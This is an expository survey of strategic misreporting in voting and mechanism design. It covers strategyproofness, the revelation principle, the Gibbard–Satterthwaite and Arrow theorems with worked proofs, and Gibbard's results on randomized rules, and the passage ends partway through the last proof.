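# Strategic Misreporting and Incentive Compatibility in Voting, Mechanism Design and Training from Feedback

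## What is strategic misreporting, and when is a rule safe against it?

Strategic misreporting means giving a procedure false information about one's preferences or beliefs to get a better result from it. It can arise wherever a rule turns many people's reports into one decision. A voter backs another candidate because her favourite has no chance, a bidder understates what a painting is worth to her, and a person paid to compare chatbot answers might misreport which ones she prefers to influence the model trained on her comparisons. Social choice theory, which deals mainly with voting, and mechanism design, which deals with rules for reaching outcomes in general, are overlapping fields that study the problem. Much of the research in both is about which rules leave people with nothing to gain from a false report.

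Five voters choosing among four options are enough to show the difficulty. Two of them rank the options A B C D, from best to worst, one ranks them D C A B, and two rank them B A C D. They use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, so the options on a ballot get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. With honest ballots, A wins with 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, while B has 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 10, C has 6 and D has 3. If one of the two voters who like B best writes B C D A instead, B still has 10 points because it was already at the top of her ballot, but A loses two points and drops to 9, so her favourite wins.

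Her opponents can play the same trick on B, and the results soon become odd:

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |
| One B-supporter reports B C D A | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Both B-supporters report B C D A | 7 | 10 | 8 | 5 | B |
| Both do so, and both A-supporters report A C D B | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7 | C |

In the last row, C wins, although four of the five people prefer both A and B to C. Whether a lie helps a voter depends on what the others write, which the voter often has to guess.

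Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman after whom the rule is named, heard this complaint in his lifetime and, according to Nisarg Shah's lecture slides, replied that his scheme was "intended only for honest men". Other rules can also reward misreporting. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives an example under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. One voter puts a first, another puts b first, and a third truly prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter votes for c, all three options tie, and an alphabetical tie-break selects a, the option she likes least. If she votes for b instead, b wins.

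### Definitions

An agent is anyone who submits a report and cares about the outcome, such as a voter or a bidder. The alternatives are the options the group must choose from, and a ranking lists them from best to worst without ties. A voting rule takes one ranking from each agent and returns a single alternative. It is one kind of mechanism, which is any procedure that turns reports into an outcome, possibly with payments or chance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz. In his 1960 formulation, participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

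A ranking doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers one alternative to another. A utility function does, by assigning each alternative a number, and it fits a ranking if higher-ranked alternatives get higher numbers. Utilities are necessary when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent ranks a over b over c and must choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. Conitzer and Walsh point out that if her utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, she should take b, because the coin toss is worth only 1.5 on average. If they are 3, 1 and 0, she should take the coin toss.

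Social welfare is the sum or average of the agents' utilities, and a false report can raise or lower it. Suppose that in the Borda example each A-supporter values A at 10 and B at 9, each B-supporter values B at 10 and A at 2, and the fifth person values A at 3 and B at 0. Total utility is then 27 if A wins and 38 if B wins, so the lie that elects B raises welfare. If the A-supporters instead value B at 2 and the B-supporters value A at 9, the rankings stay the same, but the totals become 41 for A and 24 for B, so the same lie lowers welfare.

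Manipulation is a technical term for a false report that gives the agent an outcome it truly prefers to the one an honest report would produce. The term implies no moral criticism, and Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, avoid even the word "truthtelling" because they do not think of departures from it as dishonesty. Conitzer and Walsh still see reasons to want less manipulation. A well-liked candidate can lose just because everyone expects her to, and afterwards nobody can tell from the ballots how popular she was. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than badly informed ones. People also put effort into outguessing each other that they could have used better elsewhere.

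To state the conditions exactly, write *t* for an agent's true preferences, *r* for any other report it could make, *R* for the reports of everyone else, *f* for the mechanism and *u* for a utility function that fits *t*. Where *f* involves chance, read *u* as expected utility. A mechanism is strategyproof if, for every agent and every choice of *t*, *u*, *r* and *R*,

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)).

For a rule to be safe against misreporting, honesty must serve each agent at least as well as any other report, whatever the others report and whether or not their reports are true. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, call such mechanisms "straightforward" and find them attractive because agents need not study each other and the planner need not understand anyone's psychology beyond basic self-interest. The requirement is strict, since a rule fails it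 if one agent can gain by lying at even one profile of ballots. The second row of the table is therefore enough to show that Borda fails.

A mechanism is approximately strategyproof if no lie can gain an agent more than a stated small amount ε:

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)) − ε.

Approximate strategyproofness, which limits how much an agent can gain by lying, is meaningful only if utilities share a scale, say from 0 to 1. Even then, for a voting rule that uses only rankings and involves no chance, any limit below 1 is as hard to satisfy as full strategyproofness. If a lie moves the outcome from *x* to a preferred *y*, some utility function that fits the agent's ranking puts *y* close to 1 and *x* close to 0, so the gain can be close to 1. Approximation is useful when each report changes probabilities or quantities only slightly, or when something is known about how strongly agents feel.

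Bayesian incentive compatibility relaxes a different part of the condition. Honesty has to be best only on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and supposing that they are honest:

E[u(f(t, R))] ≥ E[u(f(r, R))],

where E is the average over the others' true preferences as the agent believes them to be distributed. A strategyproof mechanism passes this test under any beliefs. The reverse fails, because an agent may regret its honesty once it learns what the others reported. There is a practical cost as well. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a planner can construct a mechanism of this sort only by knowing the agents' beliefs about one another.

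### False reports that are not strategic

A ballot reading B C D A can come from several kinds of people. One truly has that ranking. Another prefers B A C D and is burying A. A third also prefers B A C D but was tired and filled in the form wrongly. A fourth has no view on the options and was paid to spoil A's chances. Their ballots all count the same, and nobody can tell from the ballot alone which person wrote it.

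Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, counts an agent as manipulating if the ranking it states differs from its true one and gets it a better result than the true one would have. This definition doesn't mention intention, so it would include a mistake that happened to help the agent. A strategic reporter, however, responds to incentives, and has reason to stop lying if it no longer benefits her. A tired voter's mistake isn't a response to incentives, and it may well hurt her. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists fatigue and habit separately from strategic behaviour among the reasons why choices fail to reveal preferences. Collecting reports carefully helps against mistakes, and independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, whereas strategic lies by people with the same interest all push the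 result in the same direction.

Sabotage is harder to classify. If a voter has sold her vote to a friend of D, her preferences, as the theory defines them, now rank D first. A strategyproof rule gives her no reason to report anything else, and her report then contains no information about whether D is any good. If she wants to discredit the vote itself, her utility depends on something other than which alternative wins, and the inequalities above do not apply to her. Strategyproofness protects a group against strategic misreporting, but the group needs other defences against bad faith, such as limits on who may report and on how much one report can change.

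### The revelation principle

A designer looking for a good mechanism would seem to face an endless search through ballots, auctions and forms of negotiation. The revelation principle shortens it. Whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a direct mechanism, which simply asks agents for their preferences, can achieve with honest reports. (In an equilibrium no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.)

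A trading example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates strategic misreporting. A seller values an object at *w* and a buyer values it at *v*. Each knows only their own value and regards the other's as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Neither will name their true value. In one equilibrium, the seller asks 2w/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, at least over the range of values where trade can happen. They therefore trade only if *v* exceeds *w* by 1/4 or more.

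In the corresponding direct mechanism, the two instead report their values, and the mechanism does the shading for them. It trades if the reported *v* exceeds the reported *w* by at least 1/4, at the price (w + v)/3 + 1/6, which is the midpoint of the old ask and the old bid. Honest reporting now maximizes the seller's profit on average. If she reports *w′* when her value is *w*, her expected profit changes at the rate w − w′ as *w′* rises, so it is highest when *w′* = *w*. But the mechanism is not strategyproof. With w = 0.2 and v = 0.9, the honest price is about 0.53. A seller who knew the buyer's value could report 0.65, still trade, and get about 0.68.

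The general proof follows the same steps. Take any mechanism *g* and one of its equilibria. Let *s(t)* be the message that an agent with true preferences *t* sends in this equilibrium, and *S(T)* the messages of the others when their true preferences are *T*. Define a direct mechanism *h* that collects preferences, works out the equilibrium messages and feeds them into *g*:

h(t, T) = g(s(t), S(T)).

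If every agent reports honestly, *h* gives the same outcome as *g*. An agent with preferences *t* that reports *r* to *h* gets g(s(r), S(T)), the outcome it would have got in the original mechanism by sending *s(r)* instead of *s(t)*. Since *s(t)* was its best message there, it cannot gain by reporting *r*.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the original equilibrium. If *s(t)* was best on average, *h* is Bayesian incentive compatible. If *s(t)* was a dominant strategy, meaning best whatever messages the others send, *h* is strategyproof. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this second version. So if no strategyproof voting rule meets some standard, no other ballot design with dominant strategies will meet it either.

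The principle assumes that the designer is committed to using agents' reports only in the way announced. Agents report their true preferences because they trust that commitment. A broker who learns that the seller would accept 0.2 could abandon the formula and offer her 0.21, and a seller who expects this will not report 0.2. In the original auction she had less to fear because she never stated her value. The same problem arises over time. A regulated firm that admits to low costs this year may face harsher terms next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. The Academy's survey cites work on it from the 1980s.

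The next gap is that the proof shows honesty is an equilibrium of *h* but doesn't rule out worse equilibria. Suppose five voters who all prefer *x* to *y* decide by majority, which is a strategyproof rule for two alternatives. If all five vote for *y*, no one of them can change the result alone, so this too is an equilibrium. People may not play it, since voting for *x* can never hurt them. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a more troubling case, in which switching to the direct mechanism creates new dominant strategies that involve misreporting. When two agents use these strategies, they reach an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making the other worse off. The construction requires agents who are indifferent between some alternatives, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem disappears with strict rankings. The problem remains for equilibria that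 depend on beliefs. The trading auction above has infinitely many equilibria, and in the worst of them the gains from trade are zero. Eric Maskin's 1977 work started a separate field, implementation theory, which studies how to design mechanisms whose equilibria are all good.

Conitzer and Walsh report another criticism, that the principle assumes agents can compute their best strategy, however hard that is. When they cannot, a mechanism that gives them reason to lie sometimes does better than any truthful one.

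### Choosing from a menu

The inequality for strategyproofness compares every possible lie with the truth. An equivalent description, based on menus, gives a better sense of why some mechanisms satisfy it. An agent's menu, M(*R*), is the set of outcomes it can bring about by varying its own report while everyone else's reports, *R*, stay fixed. The menu therefore depends only on the others' reports. Gonczarowski and colleagues, who credit the result to Peter Hammond's 1979 work, prove that a mechanism is strategyproof if and only if each agent always receives its favourite outcome from its menu.

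To prove the equivalence, first suppose the mechanism is strategyproof. For any outcome *x* on the agent's menu, some report *r* produces *x*. Honest reporting is at least as good for the agent as *r*, so the honest outcome is at least as good as *x*. Conversely, suppose honest reporting always gives the agent its favourite outcome on the menu. The menu contains every outcome the agent can reach, including those it can reach by lying, so no lie can do better.

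Any procedure that uses the others' reports to fix a set of outcomes, and then gives the agent the one it ranks highest in that set, is strategyproof for that agent. The designer does not need to find the menu first. If agents may report any ranking, the set must be the menu, because the agent never gets anything outside it and can get any member by ranking it first.

Borda fails this test. Without one B-supporter's ballot, the other four give A 9 points, B 7, C 5 and D 3. She has 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to hand out. She can make A win, or make B win by ranking B first and A last. She can't make C or D win, because even 3 more points would leave either one below 9. Her menu is therefore A and B. She prefers B, but her honest ballot elects A.

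*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) gives the case of a voter who cannot change the result of a majority vote between Yes and No. Her menu holds one outcome, so she loses nothing by voting honestly. If her vote decides the result, her menu holds both Yes and No, and an honest vote picks the one she prefers.

Sometimes a mechanism has good menus that are hard to see from its usual description. One example is deferred acceptance, which matches doctors to hospitals in the United States. Applicants propose to institutions in the order of their lists, and each institution holds on to the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. That an applicant should list her true order is far from obvious here, but Gonczarowski and colleagues found a description that makes it clear. In their version, the procedure first runs without her and with the institutions proposing. Her menu is every institution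 that ranks her above the applicant it ended up with, and she gets whichever of these she listed highest.

Safety is easier to achieve in matching than in voting because each applicant receives her own place, while a voting rule chooses one alternative for everybody. For a voting rule to be safe, that alternative must always be every voter's favourite from her own menu. A dictatorial rule, which always picks the favourite of one fixed agent, meets this condition because the dictator's menu contains every alternative and each other voter's menu contains only the one chosen. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on preferences, dictatorial rules are the only voting rules without chance that meet it.

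## Can any voting rule be immune to manipulation?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives a negative answer for nearly all voting rules that choose among three or more alternatives. In exact form, suppose that a finite group of voters may hold and report any ranking of a finite set of alternatives, and that at least three of the alternatives can each win under some set of ballots. Then every deterministic strategyproof voting rule is dictatorial. (A rule is deterministic if the same ballots always produce the same winner.)

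The converse also holds, since a dictatorial rule gives nobody a reason to lie. As Endriss (2017) points out in *Strategic Manipulation*, the result applies as long as at least three alternatives can win, even if others on the ballot cannot. For example, if a strategyproof rule can elect only four of the ten names on a ballot, it always elects one fixed voter's favourite among those four.

### From conjecture to theorem

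In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson wrote that it "seems unlikely" that any voting procedure could remove every advantage of voting strategically. They made this conjecture in passing, in a paper mainly about something else, according to Salles's *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* (2009) adds that they proved a similar result only for what they called majority games.

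Allan Gibbard, also a philosopher, published the general proof in 1973. Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, had independently reached the same result in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish the result as it stood in the thesis because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. In 1975, Satterthwaite published a version that tied the result to Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem.

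Satterthwaite's proof is laborious, and later authors found much shorter ones. According to Eichinger (2009) in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, the proof starts with one voter and three alternatives, then adds voters one at a time. Each time, it sorts the possible rules into classes and discards every class in which somebody can gain by lying. Satterthwaite reported that 17 classes survive, and that every rule in them either has a dictator or can never elect some alternative. He referred readers to his thesis for the details.

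### The proof

The proof in Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, uses only comparisons between profiles, which are complete sets of ballots, one from each voter. It first shows that every strategyproof rule has two properties, monotonicity and unanimity.

A voting rule is monotonic if, whenever *x* wins and some voters change their ballots without moving any alternative from below *x* to above it, *x* still wins. This is stronger than requiring that extra support never hurt a winner, because the voters may also reorder the other alternatives, provided none overtakes *x*. The Borda count is not monotonic in this sense. In the five-voter example above, B wins by 10 points to 9 when one B-supporter reports B C D A. If she returns to her honest ballot, B A C D, no alternative overtakes B, but A now wins with 11 points.

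A strategyproof rule must be monotonic. To see why, suppose a single voter changes her ballot from *L* to *L′* without letting anything overtake *x*, and the winner changes from *x* to *y*. A voter whose true ranking is *L* must prefer *x* to *y*, since otherwise she would gain by reporting *L′*. So *y* is below *x* on *L*, and because nothing overtook *x*, *y* is also below *x* on *L′*. But then a voter whose true ranking is *L′* would gain by reporting *L*, so the rule is not strategyproof. If several voters change their ballots, the same argument applies to each in turn.

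Unanimity means that an alternative wins whenever every voter ranks it first. If an alternative *x* wins at some profile, then by monotonicity it still wins after every voter moves it to the top of their ballot. Reordering the alternatives below *x* doesn't move any of them above it, so *x* still wins. It therefore wins at every profile in which all the voters rank it first.

Monotonicity also implies that if some voters swap two neighbouring alternatives *a* and *b* on their ballots, the swap cannot change the winner to a third alternative *d*. Undoing the swap moves nothing past *d*, so if *d* won after the swap, it must also have won before.

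Suppose everyone ranks *a* first and *b* last, so that *a* wins. We go through the voters in a fixed order, raising *b* one place at a time on each ballot until it is first. While *b* is below *a*, nothing has overtaken *a*, so *a* keeps winning. When *b* passes *a*, the winner either stays *a* or becomes *b*. Since *b* must win once it is first on every ballot, the winner changes from *a* to *b* on one voter's ballot, and we call her the pivotal voter. The rest of the proof uses the six profiles below to show that she is a dictator. They are written for three alternatives, but the argument is the same for more.

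| Profile | Voters before the pivotal voter | Pivotal voter | Voters after her | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a c | a b c | a c b | a |
| 2 | b a c | b a c | a c b | b |
| 3 | b c a | b a c | c a b | b |
| 4 | b c a | a b c | c a b | a |
| 5 | c b a | a c b | c a b | a |
| 6 | c b a | a c b | c b a | a |

Profile 1 is the situation just before the pivotal voter raises *b* above *a*, so *a* wins, and profile 2 is the situation just after, so *b* wins.

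In profile 3, the other voters move *a* down to last place on the earlier ballots and to just above *b* on the later ones. Nothing has overtaken *b* on any ballot, so *b* still wins.

In profile 4 the pivotal voter puts *a* back above *b*. This swaps only two neighbours in her ranking, so the winner must be *a* or *b*. If *b* won, it would also have to win at profile 1, because the changes from profile 4 to profile 1 move nothing past *b*. But *b* does not win at profile 1, so *a* wins at profile 4.

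In profile 5 some voters have rearranged *b* and *c*, but nothing has overtaken *a*, which wins again.

In profile 6 the later voters swap *a* and *b*, so the winner is *a* or *b*. Suppose it is *b*. Every voter now ranks *c* above *b*, so they could all raise *c* to first place without moving anything past *b*, and *b* would still win. That contradicts unanimity, which requires *c* to win. So *a* wins in profile 6 too.

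At profile 6 the pivotal voter ranks *a* first, everyone else ranks it last, and it wins. The others cannot rank *a* any lower, so by monotonicity *a* wins whenever the pivotal voter ranks it first, however the others vote. Since *a* could have been any alternative, each alternative has some voter who can make it win by ranking it first. That voter must be the same for all of them. If one voter could do this for *x* and a different voter could do it for *y*, then *x* and *y* would both have to win whenever the first voter put *x* on top and the second put *y* on top.

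The part of the argument that derives a dictator from monotonicity is a version of a theorem that Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite published in 1977. Endriss treats it as an impossibility theorem in its own right.

### Arrow's theorem and Satterthwaite's correspondence

Arrow's 1951 theorem is about rules that turn voters' rankings into a group ranking. Economists call these social welfare functions, but "ranking rules" avoids confusion with social welfare as total utility. Arrow required a ranking rule to accept every profile and to place *x* above *y* if every voter does. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's order of *x* and *y* may depend only on how each voter orders those two. With three or more alternatives, any ranking rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

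The conditions are more restrictive than they look. For three voters and three alternatives, with ties allowed, Salles puts the number of ranking rules at about 1 followed by more than 2,400 zeros, and every rule without a dictator fails at least one condition. He adds that dictators in this sense are hard to find in history, since even Hitler and Stalin did not impose all their preferences on society.

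A group making one decision does not need a complete ranking, as Demuynck (2026) observes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that asking only for a winner does not remove Arrow's difficulty if the group also wants honest ballots.

Reny prints the proofs of the two theorems side by side, and they are almost identical. Both use the same six profiles. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, "*a* wins" becomes "*a* is at the top of the group's ranking", and independence replaces monotonicity. This proof needs an extra step at the end because Arrow's dictator must get her way on every pair of alternatives, not just on her favourite. In any profile where the pivotal voter ranks *a* above *b*, we can move *c* between them on her ballot and to the top of everyone else's. By independence, this does not change the group's order of *a* and *b*. Each voter now orders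 *a* and *c* as in profile 6, so the group places *a* above *c*. Every voter ranks *c* above *b*, so the group does too. It must therefore place *a* above *b*.

The Borda example shows why lying and irrelevant alternatives are connected. When the B-supporter changes her ballot from B A C D to B C D A, she still ranks B above A, and the other four ballots stay the same. The Borda scores now put B ahead of A, even though no voter has changed their order of the two. Her lie succeeds, and it also shows that the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

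Gibbard used this connection to derive his result from Arrow's. Vlek describes the construction, which starts with a strategyproof voting rule and compares any two alternatives by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. If at least three alternatives can win, these comparisons produce a ranking rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship. The ranking rule therefore has a dictator, who is also a dictator for the voting rule. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, formalized and computer-checked two proofs of Arrow's theorem and obtained the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary.

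In 1960, the economist William Vickrey noted that a voting rule is strategyproof if it satisfies independence and if raising an alternative on a ballot never counts against it. He conjectured that every strategyproof rule has these properties. On Eichinger's account, Satterthwaite showed that constructing a strategyproof voting rule is equivalent to constructing a ranking rule that satisfies independence, never penalizes an alternative for rising on a ballot, and excludes no result in advance. Each strategyproof voting rule corresponds to exactly one such ranking rule.

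Satterthwaite saw this correspondence as a new justification for Arrow's conditions. People often object that independence discards useful information, such as how many alternatives a voter ranks between *x* and *y*. Given the correspondence, one can reply that a voter can falsify this information whenever it suits her, as the B-supporter did. But this reply will persuade only someone who already insists on strategyproofness. Since only dictatorial rules satisfy either set of conditions, a defender of Borda can fairly answer that both sets are too strict.

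The more recent *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* defines a single condition that applies both to rules that choose a winner and to rules that produce a ranking. It proves that, with some qualifications, Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both follow from this condition, even if voters may be indifferent between alternatives.

### Two alternatives

Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two alternatives. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem singles it out among the possible methods. *Arrow's, May's, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Bhaskara, 2024) presents May's theorem as slight relief between Arrow's impossibility result and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite one.

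May asked for a rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds to support, meaning that if *x* is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, *x* wins. Only majority rule meets all three conditions. Since voters count equally, only the number of votes on each side can matter, and equal numbers must produce a tie because the alternatives also count equally. One extra vote for *x* must then break the tie in its favour, and *x* still wins with any further votes.

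Many other rules for choosing between two alternatives are strategyproof, because the only requirement is that a vote for an alternative never hurts it. For example, a club could require a two-thirds majority to change its constitution, which favours the existing one, or give its founder three votes, which favours the founder. If the number of voters is even, majority rule also needs a way to break ties, and any non-random tie-break has to favour one of the alternatives or one of the voters.

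Reny's proof fails with only two alternatives because it needs a third, *c*, to take support away from *a*. In profile 4 the later voters lower *a* until it is just above *b*, but without *c* that leaves *a* in first place. So *a* wins with the support of the pivotal voter and everyone after her, who form a majority under majority rule.

A majority vote between two options is safe from manipulation, but a series of such votes on a larger set of options may not be. Suppose three voters rank the options *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*. This is the standard example of a majority cycle: *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two votes to one. The voters first choose between *a* and *b*, then between the winner and *c*. If they all vote honestly, *a* wins the first round and loses the second, so the first voter ends up with *c*, her last choice. If she votes for *b* in the first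 round instead, *b* wins both rounds and she gets her second choice. She can gain by misreporting because her first-round vote also determines which option faces *c*.

Majority rule is immune to manipulation when voters choose between two alternatives that were fixed before anyone voted. If voters also influence which two alternatives reach the final ballot, more than two outcomes are possible, and the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

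### Do scores and approvals escape?

Supporters of other ballots can object that all of this concerns rankings. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many alternatives as she likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. Under score voting, she gives each alternative a number, and the one with the highest total wins. Voters don't submit a ranking under either method, and a voter who approves her two favourites has said nothing false about her order of preference.

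A voter prefers *b* to *a* and *a* to *c*. Eight other people each approve one alternative, and ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet. If the others give *a* and *b* four approvals each, she should approve *b* alone, which elects it by 5 to 4. Approving *a* as well would produce a tie that *a* wins. If the others instead give *c* four approvals, *a* three and *b* one, *b* cannot win and she should approve *a* to prevent *c* from winning, so no ballot is best in both cases.

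Voters have more room to exaggerate when they give scores. Her honest scores out of 10 might be 10 for *b*, 7 for *a* and 0 for *c*. If the other voters' totals are 40 for *a*, 36 for *b* and 10 for *c*, her honest scores elect *a* by 47 to 46, but she can elect *b* by lowering *a*'s score to 0. If their totals are 40 for *a*, 20 for *b* and 48 for *c*, her honest scores let *c* beat *a* by 48 to 47, but she can elect *a* by raising its score to 10.

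Gibbard covered such cases with a more general theorem about game forms, from which he derived the one about voting rules. A game form gives each participant a set of actions, called strategies, and assigns an outcome to every combination of them. The strategies can be rankings, approvals, scores, bids or complete plans for a negotiation over several rounds. As Vlek notes, a game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest, so manipulation is undefined. Gibbard instead proved that if every participant has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences, and at least three outcomes are possible, then some participant can force any of those outcomes.

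The revelation principle also lets us derive the theorem on game forms from the theorem on voting rules. If a game form gives every voter a dominant strategy for each ranking she might hold, then a voting rule that asks for rankings and plays those strategies for the voters is strategyproof. Every outcome *y* of the game form can also win under this rule. To show this, we can start from strategies that lead to *y* and replace each voter's strategy in turn with her dominant strategy for a ranking that puts *y* first. The outcome stays *y* each time, because switching to a dominant strategy can't make a voter with that ranking worse off. So if the game form has at least three outcomes, the voting rule has at least three possible winners and must have a dictator.

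We still have to show that the dictator is just as powerful in the original game form, where the others may choose strategies that the voting rule would never assign them. Suppose she uses her dominant strategy for a ranking with *x* first, but the others' strategies lead to a different outcome, *y*. If we replace their strategies, one at a time, with dominant strategies for rankings with *y* first, the outcome stays *y*, as before. But everyone is now using a strategy the voting rule would assign them, and the dictator gets *x* under that rule, which is a contradiction.

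So approvals and scores are not exceptions, though part of the objection still holds. In the approval example, neither of the voter's two useful ballots contradicts her true order, so neither is a lie. But she can no longer choose the best ballot from her own preferences alone, because she has to guess how the others will vote.

The theorem on game forms does not hold in reverse, because a game form with a dictator can still be manipulable. For example, a committee might let its chair either name the winner or abstain, in which case the other members decide by Borda. The chair is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, since she can force any outcome, but when she abstains the other members still have the usual incentives to misreport their preferences.

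### The premises

Each premise of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem marks a place where someone might look for a way out:

- The rule returns exactly one winner. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem for such rules, which they call resolute. If a rule may return several tied alternatives, one has to know how voters compare sets before one can say what counts as a gain. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz later extended the impossibility to rules of this kind.
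- At least three alternatives can win.
- Voters may hold and report any ranking. The proof depends on this throughout, because it moves alternatives around the ballots freely. If preferences are single-peaked, for example, electing the middle voter's favourite is safe.
- Chance plays no part. A rule that draws one ballot at random and elects the alternative at its top gives nobody a reason to lie.
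- Voters care only about which alternative wins, and the rule cannot charge or pay them for their reports.
- Honesty must be best against every possible set of ballots from the others. A rule under which honesty is best only on average may still exist.
- The number of voters is finite. Otherwise the search for the pivotal voter, ballot by ballot, might never end.

Ruling out ties in voters' rankings is mainly a convenience, because a strategyproof rule with three possible winners must be dictatorial even when ties are allowed. With ties, however, a dictatorial rule is no longer automatically strategyproof. If the dictator has several equal favourites, the rule may let the other voters choose among them, and depending on how they choose, they may have reason to lie.

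The listed conditions do not include fairness. Gibbard and Satterthwaite did not assume equal treatment of voters, as May's theorem does, or respect for unanimous preferences, as Arrow's does. Reny's proof uses unanimity but derives it from strategyproofness. A rule that gives some voters extra weight or favours the status quo can therefore still be manipulated, as long as at least three alternatives can win and nobody is a dictator.

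### What does not follow

The theorem guarantees at least one profile at which somebody can gain by lying, but it doesn't establish how many there are. For example, with 100 voters and three alternatives, a rule could elect the first voter's favourite unless all 99 others rank it last, in which case it elects her second choice. This rule is not dictatorial, so somebody must be able to manipulate it. The opportunity arises only when 98 of the others rank the first voter's favourite last and the remaining voter ranks it second, below the first voter's second choice. That voter can then get his own favourite elected by moving the first voter's favourite to the bottom. If every ranking is equally likely for every voter, the chance of this is less than one in 10^45. Hardly anyone would prefer this rule to Borda, although opportunities to manipulate Borda are much easier to find.

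Voters who have an opportunity to manipulate an election won't necessarily use it. A voter has to know or guess how others will vote, work out which false ballot would help, and be willing to cast it. Vlek names ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons a voter might not do this, and quotes the remark that such ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

The successful lie in the Borda example could raise or lower total utility, depending on how strongly the voters felt. The theorem uses only rankings, so it does not distinguish harmful lies from beneficial ones.

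## Does choosing by lot restore honesty?

If a group draws one ballot at random and elects the alternative at its top, nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. This is the simplest random dictatorship, a rule that draws one agent by fixed probabilities and picks that agent's favourite. Chance therefore offers a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but Gibbard showed in 1977 that very few other rules avoid the theorem this way, and none of them is attractive.

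### Comparing lotteries

A random rule turns ballots into a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability of winning. An agent judges a lottery by its expected utility. If she values her first, second and third choices at 1, x and 0, then

expected utility = P(first) + x · P(second) = (1 − x) · P(first) + x · P(first or second).

Under a strategyproof rule, an honest ballot must be the agent's best option for every x between 0 and 1. The formula then implies that this ballot gives her the highest available chance of electing her first choice, and also the highest available chance of electing one of her top two. With more alternatives, the same must hold for her top three, and so on. If a lie raised the chance of electing one of her top *k* alternatives even slightly, an agent who likes those *k* about equally and cares little for the rest would benefit from lying.

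### Gibbard's theorem

Drawing a ballot at random passes this test. So does a second scheme, in which the group draws two alternatives at random and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority. A voter who has misreported her order of the two can only help the one she likes less. A third scheme uses a coin toss to choose between the first two schemes.

Gibbard called all three unattractive. His theorem states that every strategyproof random rule is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, which depend on only one agent's ballot, and duple rules, which choose between two alternatives fixed in advance. In effect, the group draws one of these rules, by fixed probabilities, before anyone looks at the ballots. This leaves little room for a rule that uses the ballots to find a few good alternatives and draws lots only among those. Conversely, any mixture of unilateral and duple rules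 is strategyproof if each rule in it is. In the same year, Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that rules that limit the role of chance and respect unanimity are either manipulable or dictatorial.

Gibbard's proof uses the smallest possible change to a ballot, in which one agent swaps two adjacent alternatives, *x* and *y*. The same alternatives sit above the pair on the old and new ballots, and the chance of electing one of them can't change. If the swap raised it, an agent whose true ranking was the old one would gain by swapping, and if the swap lowered it, an agent whose true ranking was the new one would gain by swapping back. The same holds for any other set of alternatives that both ballots rank above all the rest. So the swap can only move probability between *x* and *y*, and never away from the one that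 rises.

When an agent swaps *x* and *y*, the amount of probability that moves between them doesn't change if another agent swaps a different pair. At least one of *x* and *y* is outside that pair, and the other agent's swap leaves its probability alone, whether or not the first agent has already swapped *x* and *y*. The amount can therefore depend only on the first agent's own ballot and on how each of the others orders *x* against *y*. Gibbard then proves that these two influences add up. The first goes into a unilateral rule for that agent and the second into a duple rule for *x* and *y*.

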